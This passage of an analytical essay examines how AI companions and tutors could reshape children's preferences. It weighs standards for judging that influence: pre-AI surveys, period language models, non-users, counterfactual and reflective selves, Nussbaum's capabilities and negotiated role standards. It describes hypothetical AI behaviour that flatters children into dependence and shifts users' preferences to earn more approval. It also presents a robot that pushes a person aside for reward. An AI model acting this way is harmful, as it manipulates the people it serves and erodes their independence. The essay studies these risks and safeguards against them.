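| Bounded influence | Depends on the baseline | Fails if the change is large | Depends on the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Passes if it is accurate | Can pass | Covers only the facts it teaches |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Passes | Fails if the condition applies | Passes if other views stay open to her |

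**Curiosity.** The tutor might change this child more than either of the other systems would, yet most people would welcome the change. Only the bounded influence condition is likely to count against it, and only if the baseline is no tutor. This suggests that the size of a change matters less than its effect on the child's later choices, because a curious child is more likely to find reasons to change her mind. The method still matters, because if the tutor kept her interested with late-night notifications and rewards for never missing a day, she might have acquired a compulsion to use it instead of curiosity. A compulsion would fail Ammann's criteria, which include whether she could stop.

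Suppose Mira's companion causes no friction. It never sulks, wants a turn or needs an apology. By 16, she takes ordinary disagreement as an insult. She can delete the app whenever she likes, but she has had little practice with people, so giving it up becomes harder every year. At 18 she says that she prefers the companion, which satisfies reflective endorsement. She may even feel less inner conflict because she no longer wants the friendships she finds so difficult, which is close to an adaptive preference.

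Mira has lost empowerment, since she can now get along with fewer people. But Kanwal and Tran call for empowerment when a system's estimate of someone's preferences is uncertain, conflicted or unstable, and the companion's estimate of Mira's preferences when she is 18 might be confident, stable and correct. A developer could cover such cases by treating every child's preferences as unsettled, however consistently the child expresses them.

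Lower tolerance for friction is not always bad. A girl whose friends humiliate her might learn from an AI companion that she doesn't have to put up with it. A questionnaire could record the same drop in tolerance for her as for Mira. But unlike Mira, she has a good reason to avoid those particular friends and can still make others.

Suppose an AI tutor teaches a contested moral view, such as that eating animals is wrong. It presents the facts accurately, answers objections fairly and doesn't mark pupils down for disagreeing. Hohl would allow a parent to do this, but Clayton would object if the parent aimed to convert the child. Ammann's criteria seem to permit it, because the child can weigh the arguments and reject them.

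An AI tutor can influence far more children than a parent can. Suppose 20% of children would come to hold a view anyway, and the tutor persuades 8% of the rest, which was the median persuasion rate for the Chinese textbooks. An equally persuasive parent of two would change 0.13 minds on average, while a tutor with 10 million pupils would change 640,000. Even if every lesson met Hohl's standards for honest argument, the children would lose some of the outside influences that Hohl also requires, because friends who might have disagreed with them would have had the same tutor. Ammann's criteria and Kanwal and Tran's conditions mostly apply to one person at a time, so neither set handles this problem well.

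A tutor could instead teach several views on the subject equally well, or schools could choose among tutors with different outlooks. Complete neutrality would go too far. Hohl thinks all children must learn some core views about justice and morality, and Millum thinks parents who refused to make any value judgements would fail in their duty. A tutor should therefore be able to teach that cruelty is wrong without also presenting a case for cruelty. Someone has to decide which moral questions tutors should treat as open, and under Gutmann's division of authority an AI company could not make that decision alone.

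## Can people not shaped by AI serve as the standard?

The circularity argument would be much weaker if developers had a standard that their own systems do not influence. The simplest candidate is the preferences of people not shaped by AI. Developers could look for these in records made before AI was common, among adults who grew up without it, or among children who hardly use it. They could also try to work out what a person like Mira would have wanted if she had never had a companion.

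### Records from before AI

In the retraining example, a survey from before AI would still show that people originally wanted 40 points of agreement. No later chatbot can change what people answered in 2020, which is the great advantage of old surveys, texts and ratings.

But the record has to come from a particular year, and values were already changing before chatbots existed. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used the World Values Survey to track values in 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023. Values moved steadily in one direction in ten countries and reversed direction in six, including Japan and India. So the choice of year would partly determine what counted as drift.

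Individual preferences go out of date much faster. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked about 400 people, in several sessions over up to two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. When the same pair of patients came up again, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models fitted to the same person's answers from different sessions also agreed less when the sessions were further apart.

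Old surveys cover only what people thought to ask at the time. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reuses a 1936 poll question about whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. A standard built from such polls would give no guidance on how often an AI companion should agree with a child, and it would preserve the assumption that a wife's job needs other people's approval.

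Language models trained only on old text seem to solve part of this problem, because researchers can ask them anything. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931. Some later text slipped in, and talkie learned about the United Nations from it. The researchers also used Claude to judge talkie's answers while training it to converse. They concede that this made its behaviour less true to the period, and an earlier, smaller version spoke in listicles after that training.

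In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter when they taught their model to converse, limiting its practice answers to words from a historical passage and a short list of function words. But Claude wrote some of the practice questions, and nearly 98% of the training text came from one collection of digitised library books. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* points out that the printed record favours well-off, literate people and leaves out many women. Yakura and colleagues therefore warn that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the time believed.

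A model whose training data ends in 2021 would suit this purpose better than one whose data ends in 1930, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a family of models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024. But it also cites findings that language models do worse on text from after their training period, and that making them larger does not fix this. Such a model would therefore be least reliable on new questions, which are what developers would most need it for. Modern models are no substitute either. When Daryani and colleagues asked four of them to answer as a country's population would have in a given year, the models reproduced only about half to two-thirds of the change in the ten countries where answers had shifted steadily.

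The past can also look like a better standard than it was. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 240 people rated how much people 100 years ago valued being kind and honest, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among those who then spent a session predicting talkie's moral judgements, the average rating fell from 5.5 to 4.7, while it barely changed among those who predicted a modern model's judgements. A developer choosing a pre-AI standard could easily overrate the past in the same way.

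### Learning from how values changed

Historical text can also show how people revised their values. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) want AI systems to learn from that process, so that the systems do not contribute to value lock-in by entrenching the moral blind spots of their own time. The researchers collected text from the 13th to the 21st century and trained two language models per century to stand in for people of the period. They then used a set of questions to measure each model's values on 19 dimensions.

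*ProgressGym* sets an AI system three tasks. The first is to keep up as the simulated people change from century to century. The second is to match the values of later centuries before seeing them. The third resembles the childhood loop because the simulated people also learn from the AI's output, and the AI is scored on how closely their values come to match those of later centuries.

On this third task, a system that projected past trends forward scored 39.0, while one that followed people's current values scored 36.7. Both were trained without a reward model. With RLHF, projecting trends broke the system's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and found that their simulated people reflected historical trends only weakly. One likely reason is that every simulated person, even those from the 13th century, was built from Llama 3, which had already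 been trained on modern text.

The researchers say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but the second and third tasks give higher scores for closeness to the values of later centuries, whatever those values are. This seems harmless when the later century has abolished slavery. If someone extended the data to 2100, however, AI would have helped form the later values, and the score would count AI's influence as progress.

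### Adults who grew up without AI

Unlike an archive, people who grew up before chatbots can answer new questions, including questions about AI companions for children. Their ratings could also limit how far the system drifts. In the retraining example, the fifth of ratings that came from people AI didn't reach had this effect.

However, older adults use AI too. If the people behind that fifth moved half as far as the system did, the system would settle at 51.1 instead of 47.1. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite surveys in which younger people seem more willing to take guidance from AI, so AI probably influences older raters less, though still to some degree. Older raters also can't reliably correct for this influence by remembering what they used to want, because later experience affects people's memories of their earlier views.

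Age is another complication. Kanwal and Tran cite long-term studies in which people's personalities change during adulthood in ways that suggest more self-control and more concern for the distant future. A 65-year-old who wants franker advice than Mira does may have liked flattery at 18 as well.

This standard would also expire, because the people who grew up without AI will eventually die. On the timetable used for the retraining example, the youngest of them will be about 44 in 2060 and 69 in 2085. Long before they are gone, they would have a strange authority over younger people. Suppose Americans had let only people who were already adults in 1936 decide whether married women should work. By 1976 the youngest of those deciding would have been about 60, and most of the women affected would have had no say. Older people's views can show that younger people want something different, but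 that difference doesn't give older people the right to overrule them.

### Children who hardly use AI

Comparing children of the same age in the same year avoids the problems of ageing and of old records. Such comparisons are still possible because many children have not yet tried a chatbot.

Children whose parents forbid AI are not a random sample. Their parents may also praise them less, supervise homework more closely or belong to a strict religious community. If 50% of these children wanted an adviser who agreed with them, compared with 60% of other children, these differences, rather than the lack of AI, could explain the whole gap. Using this group as the standard would also mean adopting its other values, including any unrelated to AI.

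AI can also reach non-users through their friends. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment in which simple programs encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and cooperation rose overall. Suppose AI companions raise their users' taste for agreement by 10 points, and non-users' taste for it rises by 4 points through contact with classmates who use them. Researchers comparing the two groups would find a difference of 6 points. If the non-users' taste also rose by 10, they would find no difference, even though every child had changed.

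To guarantee a group uninfluenced by AI, a government would have to keep some children away from AI and from most other children, since friends pass on its influence. Those children would lose friends, useful tutoring and advice so that other people could use them as a standard. They would also become less comparable with everyone else as adult life came to depend on AI. Giving some children an AI companion a few months later than others would do far less harm, but it would provide only a temporary comparison group for research, not a lasting standard.

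### Is anyone still uninfluenced?

In June 2026, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argued that clean training data cannot solve this problem, because AI may influence people's behaviour before anyone records it. In their view, keeping old data, filtering out AI-written text and paying people for new writing all assume that an AI-free human baseline still exists.

This is a strong argument against relying on newly collected data, but a weaker one against old data. ChatGPT can't have influenced ratings from 2019, though those ratings are out of date and recommendation systems were already influencing people by then. Independence is also a matter of degree. If AI moves everyone in the same direction, comparing heavy users with light users will understate the change but still reveal some of it.

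### What Mira would have wanted

A more ambitious approach is to compare Mira with herself, as she would have been without the companion. Carroll and colleagues formalise this using the changing reward functions from their account of Bob. With $r_t(\theta)$ again the person's score for step $t$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ the policy of doing nothing, the natural-shift objective judges each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the system:

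$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,r_t(\theta)\Big]$$

If Bob started as a conspiracy theorist, this would not keep him one forever, as training on initial preferences would. He would recover after one step if left alone, so the system shows him one more conspiracy theory and then stops.

But the objective can overrule the actual person's preferences. Suppose that without her companion, Mira would have had a 60% chance of wanting agreement at 18 and a 40% chance of wanting honest criticism. The version of her that wants agreement scores it at 1 and criticism at −1. The version that wants criticism scores agreement at −2 and criticism at 2. The expected score is −0.2 for agreeing and 0.2 for criticising, so the system criticises. The real Mira, who grew up with the companion and wants agreement, gets criticism because of preferences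 she might have had without it.

Natural-shift training does not rule out harmful influence either. Derek would have kept his ambition to be a poet if left alone, so the system judges every step by that ambition and makes him a miserable poet. The constrained objective prevents this by serving people's actual preferences while forbidding any change in how those preferences develop:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}r_t(\theta_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

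Such a system would leave Bob and Derek alone, but it would also never nudge Diana to exercise. Under this objective, the system should do nothing in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples. An AI tutor that made a child curious would break the constraint, since the child would not otherwise have become so curious.

### Removing the motive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a less strict approach that lets a system affect people's preferences but removes its incentive to do so. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, and they give political beliefs as a possible example.

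In their illustration, a robot is fetching an ice cream. The long route earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. To prevent this, the researchers treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the reward as if the robot's actions could not change it. If $Z$ is the delicate part, $a$ the action and $\bar a$ a default action, the two calculations are

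$$\text{ordinary: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,Z_a)\big]\qquad\qquad\text{path-specific: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

Here $Z_a$ is what the delicate part becomes after action $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is what it would have become by default. The path-specific calculation counts the person as still on the path after a push, so pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short route. The robot therefore has no reason to change the delicate part, though it still responds when that part changes.

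For a companion, the delicate part would be Mira's preferences. If flattering her for years would make her easier to please, the calculation would leave out the extra approval that this brought. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate what her preferences would have been by default, and each is harder to apply to a child:

| Default | What the developer assumes | Difficulty with a nine-year-old |
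|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | Her preferences stay as they are now | She would normally outgrow many of them |
| State baseline | They follow a known rule of development | The rule comes from other children, who may use AI too |
| Policy baseline | They change as they would under a trusted system | Someone must choose that system and predict years of its effects |

The researchers tested all three in a simulated news service whose readers grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Each version slowed the drift in readers' preferences without making recommendations much less accurate, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Likewise, a path-specific companion with no incentive to change Mira could flatter her because she already enjoys it, and leave her fonder of flattery.

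The method therefore protects people only if a system's unintended effects are mild. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and think it plausible for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many directions. It is much less plausible for a nine-year-old's weak and changeable tastes. The calculation also needs a good simulation or strong assumptions, because experiments alone cannot reveal the relevant effect over more than one step.

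### Which childhood without AI?

All these methods need a specific alternative to the AI system. For a news feed, that might be a random selection of articles. For a childhood, "no AI" could mean that Mira has no companion while her friends keep theirs, or that nobody has one. In the second case, her school and friends might also be different, and her teachers might plan lessons differently.

The choice of comparison can greatly change the measured effect. Suppose Mira's taste for agreement would score 40 in a world without AI companions, 55 if only her friends had them, and 60 if she had one too. Her own companion then accounts for 5 points, and companions in general account for 20. The company that makes her companion could get an effect close to zero by measuring what would change if it withdrew its product, since Mira might switch to a rival that flattered her just as much. Every company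 could pass this test even though their products had together raised her score by 20 points.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the policy of doing nothing is hard to define in practice, and they recommend more caution where it is hardest to define. Their definitions also assume a person who already has some way of judging what the system does. A baby has no opinion on honest advice yet, and many of her later preferences will depend on who raises her.

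A childhood without AI is also not necessarily better. Without AI, a lonely child might stay lonely for a few more years, and a girl whose parents taught her to despise a minority might go on despising it. If a chatbot helped her question what they taught, the natural-shift objective would favor the prejudice, and the constrained objective would forbid the help.

### Using baselines to detect change

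These baselines are more useful for finding out whether preferences have changed than for deciding whether the change is bad. Researchers can detect change with a baseline that doesn't represent good or even typical values, as long as they understand how it is wrong.

The kidney study shows that researchers would have to allow for people changing their answers when asked again. Suppose 60 in 100 people prefer an adviser who agrees with them, and 12 of the 100 later change their answer. If 6 switch in each direction, the total is still 60, and the changes may be only noise. If 10 switch towards agreement and 2 away from it, the total rises to 68. In a large enough sample, a one-sided shift like that would need an explanation, though AI would be only one possibility.

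Researchers can check the baselines against one another because each has a different flaw. Old surveys can't have been influenced by later AI, but people may have changed since then for other reasons. Older adults may differ from young people because of their age, and children who avoid AI come from different kinds of families. If all three comparisons showed the same shift towards agreement, a flaw in one baseline would be unlikely to explain it. If only the comparison with older adults showed it, age would be a good first guess at the cause.

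A comparison like this would flag a generation for becoming more curious as readily as for becoming fonder of flattery. We would need a standard for what is good for people to decide which of those changes to correct, and a record of what people used to want does not provide one.

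## Can reflection, basic needs or shared norms serve as the standard?

A standard for what is good for people doesn't have to come from people whom AI has never influenced. A developer could ask what Mira would want after careful reflection, what every person she might become would accept, what any child needs, or how a good tutor or friend should behave. Each answer can differ from what Mira says she wants, but nine years with an AI companion might change these answers too.

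### What a person would want on reflection

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton argued that a person's good is what he would want for himself if he were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear liquids. The informed Lonnie is advising the real one, so he need not want the same things for himself. Likewise, a fully informed Mira might not need practice at taking criticism, but she could still want the real Mira to get some.

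The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended this idea to humanity in 2004. Under his proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes coincided.

Carroll and colleagues treat this as an example of the privileged-reward objective, which scores every step by one specially chosen reward function, $\theta^*$:

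$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}r_t(\theta^*)\Big]$$

Suppose a reflective Mira would give honest criticism 5 points and flattery −5. A companion that taught the real Mira to love flattery would still lose 5 points each time it flattered her, so it would gain nothing from her new taste.

Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this objective given a good $\theta^*$, but finding one requires a moral judgement that can't be derived mathematically. A poor choice, such as Derek's ambition to be a poet, would still leave him miserable. If developers estimate $\theta^*$ by asking Mira to reflect, her companion can influence what she tells them.

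### Objections to the ideal adviser

Norlin (1995) reviews an article in which the philosopher Connie Rosati raises two objections to ideal advisers. One is that a person may not care what her adviser wants for her. For example, the adviser needs empathy to understand how a blunt remark hurts a friend, but if the real person has no empathy, she may be unmoved by the adviser's wishes.

Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of obtuseness requires becoming a different person, because normally only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate each life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

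Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. The objections also apply only to theories that require full information. A theory could instead appeal to what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing.

That reply works less well for someone whose capabilities AI helped to form. If Mira has never had to make up after a quarrel, she may be unable to see why anyone would value a friendship that includes quarrels. An adviser limited to what Mira can appreciate would be unable to see this either, while an adviser without that limit might recommend friendships she doesn't want, so Rosati's first objection would apply again.

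The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, though sympathetic to the general idea, argued in 2021 that ideal reflection may not give a single answer. For example, an altruist might have to decide whether her ideal reflection includes reading a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists into egoists. She would probably say no before reading it and yes afterwards. The order in which people learn things could matter too, so two equally well-informed versions of Mira might want different things.

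Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right procedure. One is to use the same procedure for everyone, such as learning all the facts, but this might produce a being so unlike Mira that she has little reason to follow its wishes. Another is to choose how she should reflect based on her present views, but then nothing can correct those views. The last is to let her idealised self decide, which is circular. Brainwashing could also pass this last test, because its victims may approve of what happened to them.

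Different procedures might still lead to many of the same conclusions. Carlsmith doubts, for instance, that many of his idealised selves would try to eat as many bricks as possible. Developers could therefore limit themselves to conclusions that many ways of reflecting support. But every version of Mira starts from the same childhood, so their agreement wouldn't show what the companion had contributed.

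### Childhood and the habits of reflection

A simple model shows when reflection can undo an AI-shaped preference. Let $V_0$ be Mira's taste for agreement on a 100-point scale before she reflects, and let $R$ be the level that her way of reasoning supports. If each round of reflection removes half the distance between them, her taste after $n$ rounds is

$$V_n=R+(V_0-R)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

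Suppose $R$ is 40 and the companion has raised her taste to 60. Three rounds of reflection bring it down to 42.5. But the companion may also have taught her to judge an argument by how supported it makes her feel, which might raise $R$ to 55. Three rounds would then leave her taste at about 55.6, and further reflection would never bring it below 55.

Nobody has measured how AI affects the way children reflect. In the tests with simulated children, chatbots scored worst on supporting users' own thinking, which is some reason for concern. But an AI tutor that kept asking Mira for evidence might help by bringing $R$ closer to what she would conclude with better habits of thought.

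One response is to set aside everything a child learned from others and let only her natural self reflect. *Freedom and Influence in Formative Education* rejects a similar attempt to identify a child's own desires with innate ones. It argues that a desire is a person's own if she has first-person authority over it, meaning roughly that she can make up her own mind about it. Desires she acquired through education can meet this standard. So there may be no untaught Mira to consult. Yudkowsky's proposal faces the same difficulty, because someone would have to specify how the imagined people grew up, including whether they had AI companions.

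### Acting only when every possible self approves

Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective that avoids choosing among a person's possible selves. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}r_t(\theta)\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}r_t(\theta)\Big]\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta$$

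Several policies may pass. The system then has to choose one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. In this invented example, doing nothing scores 0:

| A self Mira could become | Daily reading tutor | Weekly reading tutor | Flattering companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen reader | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Reluctant reader | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Lover of honest advice | 3 | 2 | −6 |

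Both tutors pass, but the flattering companion fails because one self objects. The system picks the daily tutor, which two selves prefer to the other tutor and none likes less. But if Mira could also become someone who resents having had a tutor and scores both tutors at −1, only doing nothing would pass.

The result is the same for Bob, whose original self vetoes the conspiracy theories, and for Diana, whose tired self vetoes the nudge to exercise. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good actions, developers should ask whether to build it at all. Still, this objective is the only one of their eight that never leaves any self worse off, by that self's own standard, than if the system did nothing.

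Each person a system could turn Mira into can veto its plans, so a very persuasive companion, which could turn her into many different people, would face the tightest limits. But a nine-year-old could become almost anyone, so nearly anything a tutor could do for her, perhaps even teaching her to read, might meet an objection from at least one of the adults she could become.

Earlier AI influence could also remove a veto. If a society became so used to flattery that no child could grow up to value honest advice, the self who objects to the flattering companion would no longer be reachable, and the companion would meet the standard.

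### When changing tastes still give a consistent ranking

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist von Weizsäcker compares judging an economy by preferences it has changed to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. The rod can still be useful to someone who knows how its length changes.

Von Weizsäcker assumes that people come to value what they have. More exactly, if someone who is used to $x$ prefers $y$, they will still prefer $y$ to $x$ once they are used to $y$. A Berliner who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences adaptive, a broader use of the term than Elster's, which concerns options that people can't have.

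This table gives Mira's scores for three kinds of adviser, depending on which one she is used to:

| Mira is used to | Gentle | Balanced | Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle advice | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Balanced advice | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Frank advice | 2 | 6 | 9 |

If Mira is used to gentle advice, she won't switch straight to a frank adviser, because she rates frank advice 3 and gentle advice 5. But she will accept a balanced adviser, and once she is used to that one, she will prefer a frank one and won't want to go back. Frank advice therefore ranks highest, even though she would have rejected it at the start.

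Mira's choices can't go round in a circle. She gives each adviser its highest score when she is used to it, so each switch she accepts leads to a higher score once she has adapted, from 5 to 7 to 9.

Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, proves a similar result for preferences without numerical scores. Under certain further conditions, improvements never circle back to their starting point if and only if preferences are adaptive. For example, preferences must change smoothly as the options change, and people must prefer more of every good to less. Without such conditions, even adaptive preferences can produce a circle. Someone used to A might prefer B, someone used to B might prefer C, and someone used to C might prefer A, so three apparent improvements would lead back to A.

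Some people tire of whatever they have. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, calls such tastes "anti-adaptive" and notes that they can make a series of changes look like improvements even though the last one leads back to the start. If a child with a gentle AI companion always came to want a frank one, and then a gentle one again, a company could keep selling her each switch as an upgrade.

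A consistent ranking can still be a bad one. Suppose Mira always prefers slightly more flattery than she is used to. Her choices don't form a circle, but the resulting ranking puts constant flattery at the top. Von Weizsäcker also assumes that people would rather have a series of improvements than stay as they are, even knowing their tastes will change along the way. But many people would refuse a series of enjoyable drinks that ended in alcoholism.

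He counts it as an advantage of markets that an entrepreneur can launch a product that most people would reject beforehand but approve of once they are used to it. That could happen with a good invention, but it is also what critics of AI companions worry about.

### Weighting past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise among a person's past, present and future selves. She gives each self a weight and chooses the option with the highest weighted score, so no self has a veto.

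Suppose Mira at 9 would give an honest companion 8 points and a flattering one 2. By 18 she would be used to whichever companion she had, and would give the honest one 6 or the flattering one 10. If $w$ is the weight on her future self, the totals are

$$\text{honest: }\ 8(1-w)+6w\qquad\qquad\text{flattering: }\ 2(1-w)+10w$$

With equal weights, the honest companion wins 7 to 6. With a weight of 0.7 on the future, the flattering one wins 7.6 to 6.6. Giving weight to Mira's present self reduces the reward for changing her but doesn't remove it.

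The method also needs scores that mean the same thing at 9 and at 18. Otherwise a companion could do better just by making Mira give higher scores. An adult can choose her own weights for decisions about her own life, but parents or a company would have to choose them for a nine-year-old. A company would have an obvious interest in favouring her older self, who would be its customer.

### What every child needs

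The philosopher Martha Nussbaum starts from what people are able to do and be instead of what they want. She argues that a just society must secure a minimum level of ten capabilities for everyone:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, which includes planning one's own life
- affiliation with other people
- living with concern for other species
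- play
- control over one's political and material environment

Nussbaum defends a list of this kind partly because people may come to accept bad conditions. By this standard, if a frictionless companion had left Mira unable to get along with people, she would lack affiliation, and her satisfaction at 18 wouldn't excuse that. Nussbaum generally wants adults to have the opportunities on the list, whether or not they use them. With children, she accepts that society may require the activity itself, as it does with compulsory schooling.

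The list is harder to influence than Mira's preferences, but people wrote it and can revise it. Nussbaum treats it as open to change and hopes that people with different religions and philosophies can support it. The economist Amartya Sen, who founded the capabilities approach, declined to endorse one fixed list and preferred to leave the choice to public discussion. If most of the people in that discussion grew up with AI, AI could influence the list through them.

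The list also leaves contested questions open. It includes concern for other species, but doesn't determine whether an AI tutor may teach that eating animals is wrong. Its requirement of practical reason doesn't establish whether an adviser should agree with a child 40% or 60% of the time.

Measures of child development are more specific. The Early Development Instrument, a Canadian questionnaire for kindergarten teachers, covers physical health, social competence, emotional maturity, language and thinking, and communication. The Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, which the psychiatrist Robert Goodman published in 1997, has 25 items. Parents or teachers report, among other things, whether the child has at least one good friend and whether she usually does what adults request. Some parents would object to counting obedience as a strength.

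Even if a question's wording stays the same, the adults who answer it may change. Suppose that 80 in 100 children have a good human friend, and 10 of the others have only an AI companion. If parents who grew up with AI count companions as friends, the figure rises from 80 to 90 although no child has gained a human friend. A vocabulary test or a count of afternoons with classmates would be less affected, but neither would be a good measure of kindness or judgement.

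Some recent proposals would judge AI by whether people flourish. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI could become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. Ruan would instead measure how much a system adds to people's lasting capabilities, and wouldn't let a gain in one capability make up for a critical shortfall in another. A tutor that improved Mira's maths but left her without friends would fail this test, however good her maths became. But Ruan's method requires someone to choose a baseline, a time span and a legitimate way of deciding such questions.

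*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also argues that AI should support flourishing, which it takes to include health, meaning, character and close relationships. It recognises that a company could impose its own idea of a good life and call it help, so it proposes that users authorise a system to serve their longer-term goals. That is a reasonable safeguard for adults, but a nine-year-old can't give the same kind of authorisation.

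### Standards for an AI's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards for its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A general assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant, while a system with a narrower job would follow standards for that job. They favour agreement over adding up people's preferences, partly because ordinary preference data mix judgements about how a system should behave with overall likes and dislikes.

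This works best for roles that are older than AI. People expect a teacher to correct mistakes and help pupils manage without her, so an AI tutor that kept Mira dependent would fail by that standard even if she loved it. There are no such established expectations for a child's artificial companion. A friend may take the child's side, a nanny sets limits and a toy has no duties, so a company could pick whichever comparison suited its product.

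Negotiation can also bring back the circularity, because AI may have shaped the preferences of the people negotiating. Suppose a rule that companions must tell children when they are wrong has the support of 70% of adults who grew up without AI, but only 50% of those who grew up with it. If the adult population changes on the same timetable as the raters in the retraining example, support falls to 66% in 2045, 60% in 2060 and 50% in 2085.

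If adopting the rule required a two-thirds majority, it would pass in 2026 and fail in 2045. If repealing it also required two-thirds, a rule adopted in 2026 would still be in force in 2085. A high threshold therefore protects whatever people agreed on first, even if it is a mistake. The children who have to live with the rule would have no vote at any of these dates.

An agreement can also depend on the quality of people's reasons rather than the number of supporters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour contractualist methods, which look for principles that people could justify to one another. Researchers can test a reason such as "Children who never hear disagreement can't learn to handle it", and the result need not depend on how the negotiators grew up, but a reason such as "Disagreement is unkind" is harder to test.

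### Recording the reasons behind preferences

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems and institutions should keep track of such reasons. They point out that if someone puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or under social pressure. Written principles can capture more than choices do, but a phrase such as "be supportive" doesn't specify what the support is for.

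They propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about, why they care about it and how their values fit together. Such a model might record that Mira wants agreement because she sees it as a sign of loyalty. An adviser could then tell her she is wrong and show loyalty in another way.

Edelman and colleagues also want these models to separate changes that people would endorse on reflection from manipulation and drift. A bare list of preferences can't do this, because it would record the rejection of slavery as an arbitrary change of taste rather than as progress. But if the companion taught Mira both to want agreement and to see it as loyalty, her reason would fully support her preference.

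Richer models would still make influence easier to notice. If surveys recorded why people wanted advisers who agreed with them, researchers could see that a reason rare in 2026 had become common by 2045. But they would need to ask the right questions. Edelman and colleagues note that to find out whether someone values integrity, researchers must know to ask about keeping promises under pressure, or telling the truth when it is unkind. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

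### Comparing the four standards

| Standard | Resistance to AI influence | Room for moral change | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Good for acquired tastes, poor for habits of reasoning | Large | Low, because nobody can observe an ideal self |
| Approval by every possible self | High while objecting selves remain reachable | Very small | Low, because it requires a forecast of every self |
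| Needs and capabilities | High for tested skills and health, lower for adults' ratings | Moderate, through revision of the list | High for basic needs, low for contested values |
| Role standards | Moderate, because AI may influence the negotiators | Large if people can amend them | High for tutors, lower for companions |

Resistance to influence isn't always an advantage. Suppose that by 2060 many adults who grew up with AI think people used to criticise children too harshly. Their AI companions may have made them oversensitive, or they may have noticed something that earlier generations missed. A standard that ignored their view would protect against the oversensitivity, but it would block progress if they had noticed something real.

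Evidence about needs can settle part of such a dispute. If children who hear less criticism learn as much, make as many friends and recover as well from setbacks as other children, that supports the new view. If they do worse, the adults' sincere approval doesn't cancel the harm. But if gently treated children turn out slightly happier and slightly less independent, researchers can report both results but can't say which matters more. People would have to weigh them through reflection or negotiation, and AI may already have influenced their judgement.

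A developer could therefore treat basic needs as a minimum and use negotiated role standards for everything above it. Even if AI had influenced the negotiators, they couldn't approve a companion that left children unable to read, reason or keep a friend. This seems more workable than relying on any of the four standards alone, but people would still have to interpret the minimum. Nussbaum's list, for example, includes play and affiliation, and the adults of 2060 would have to decide whether an afternoon with an AI companion counts as either.

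## How could the influence be measured and limited?

Any standard for judging AI companions and tutors would be easier to apply if researchers knew how strongly these systems change what children want. The most reliable way to find out is to randomly assign which system each child uses.

### An experiment with two tutors

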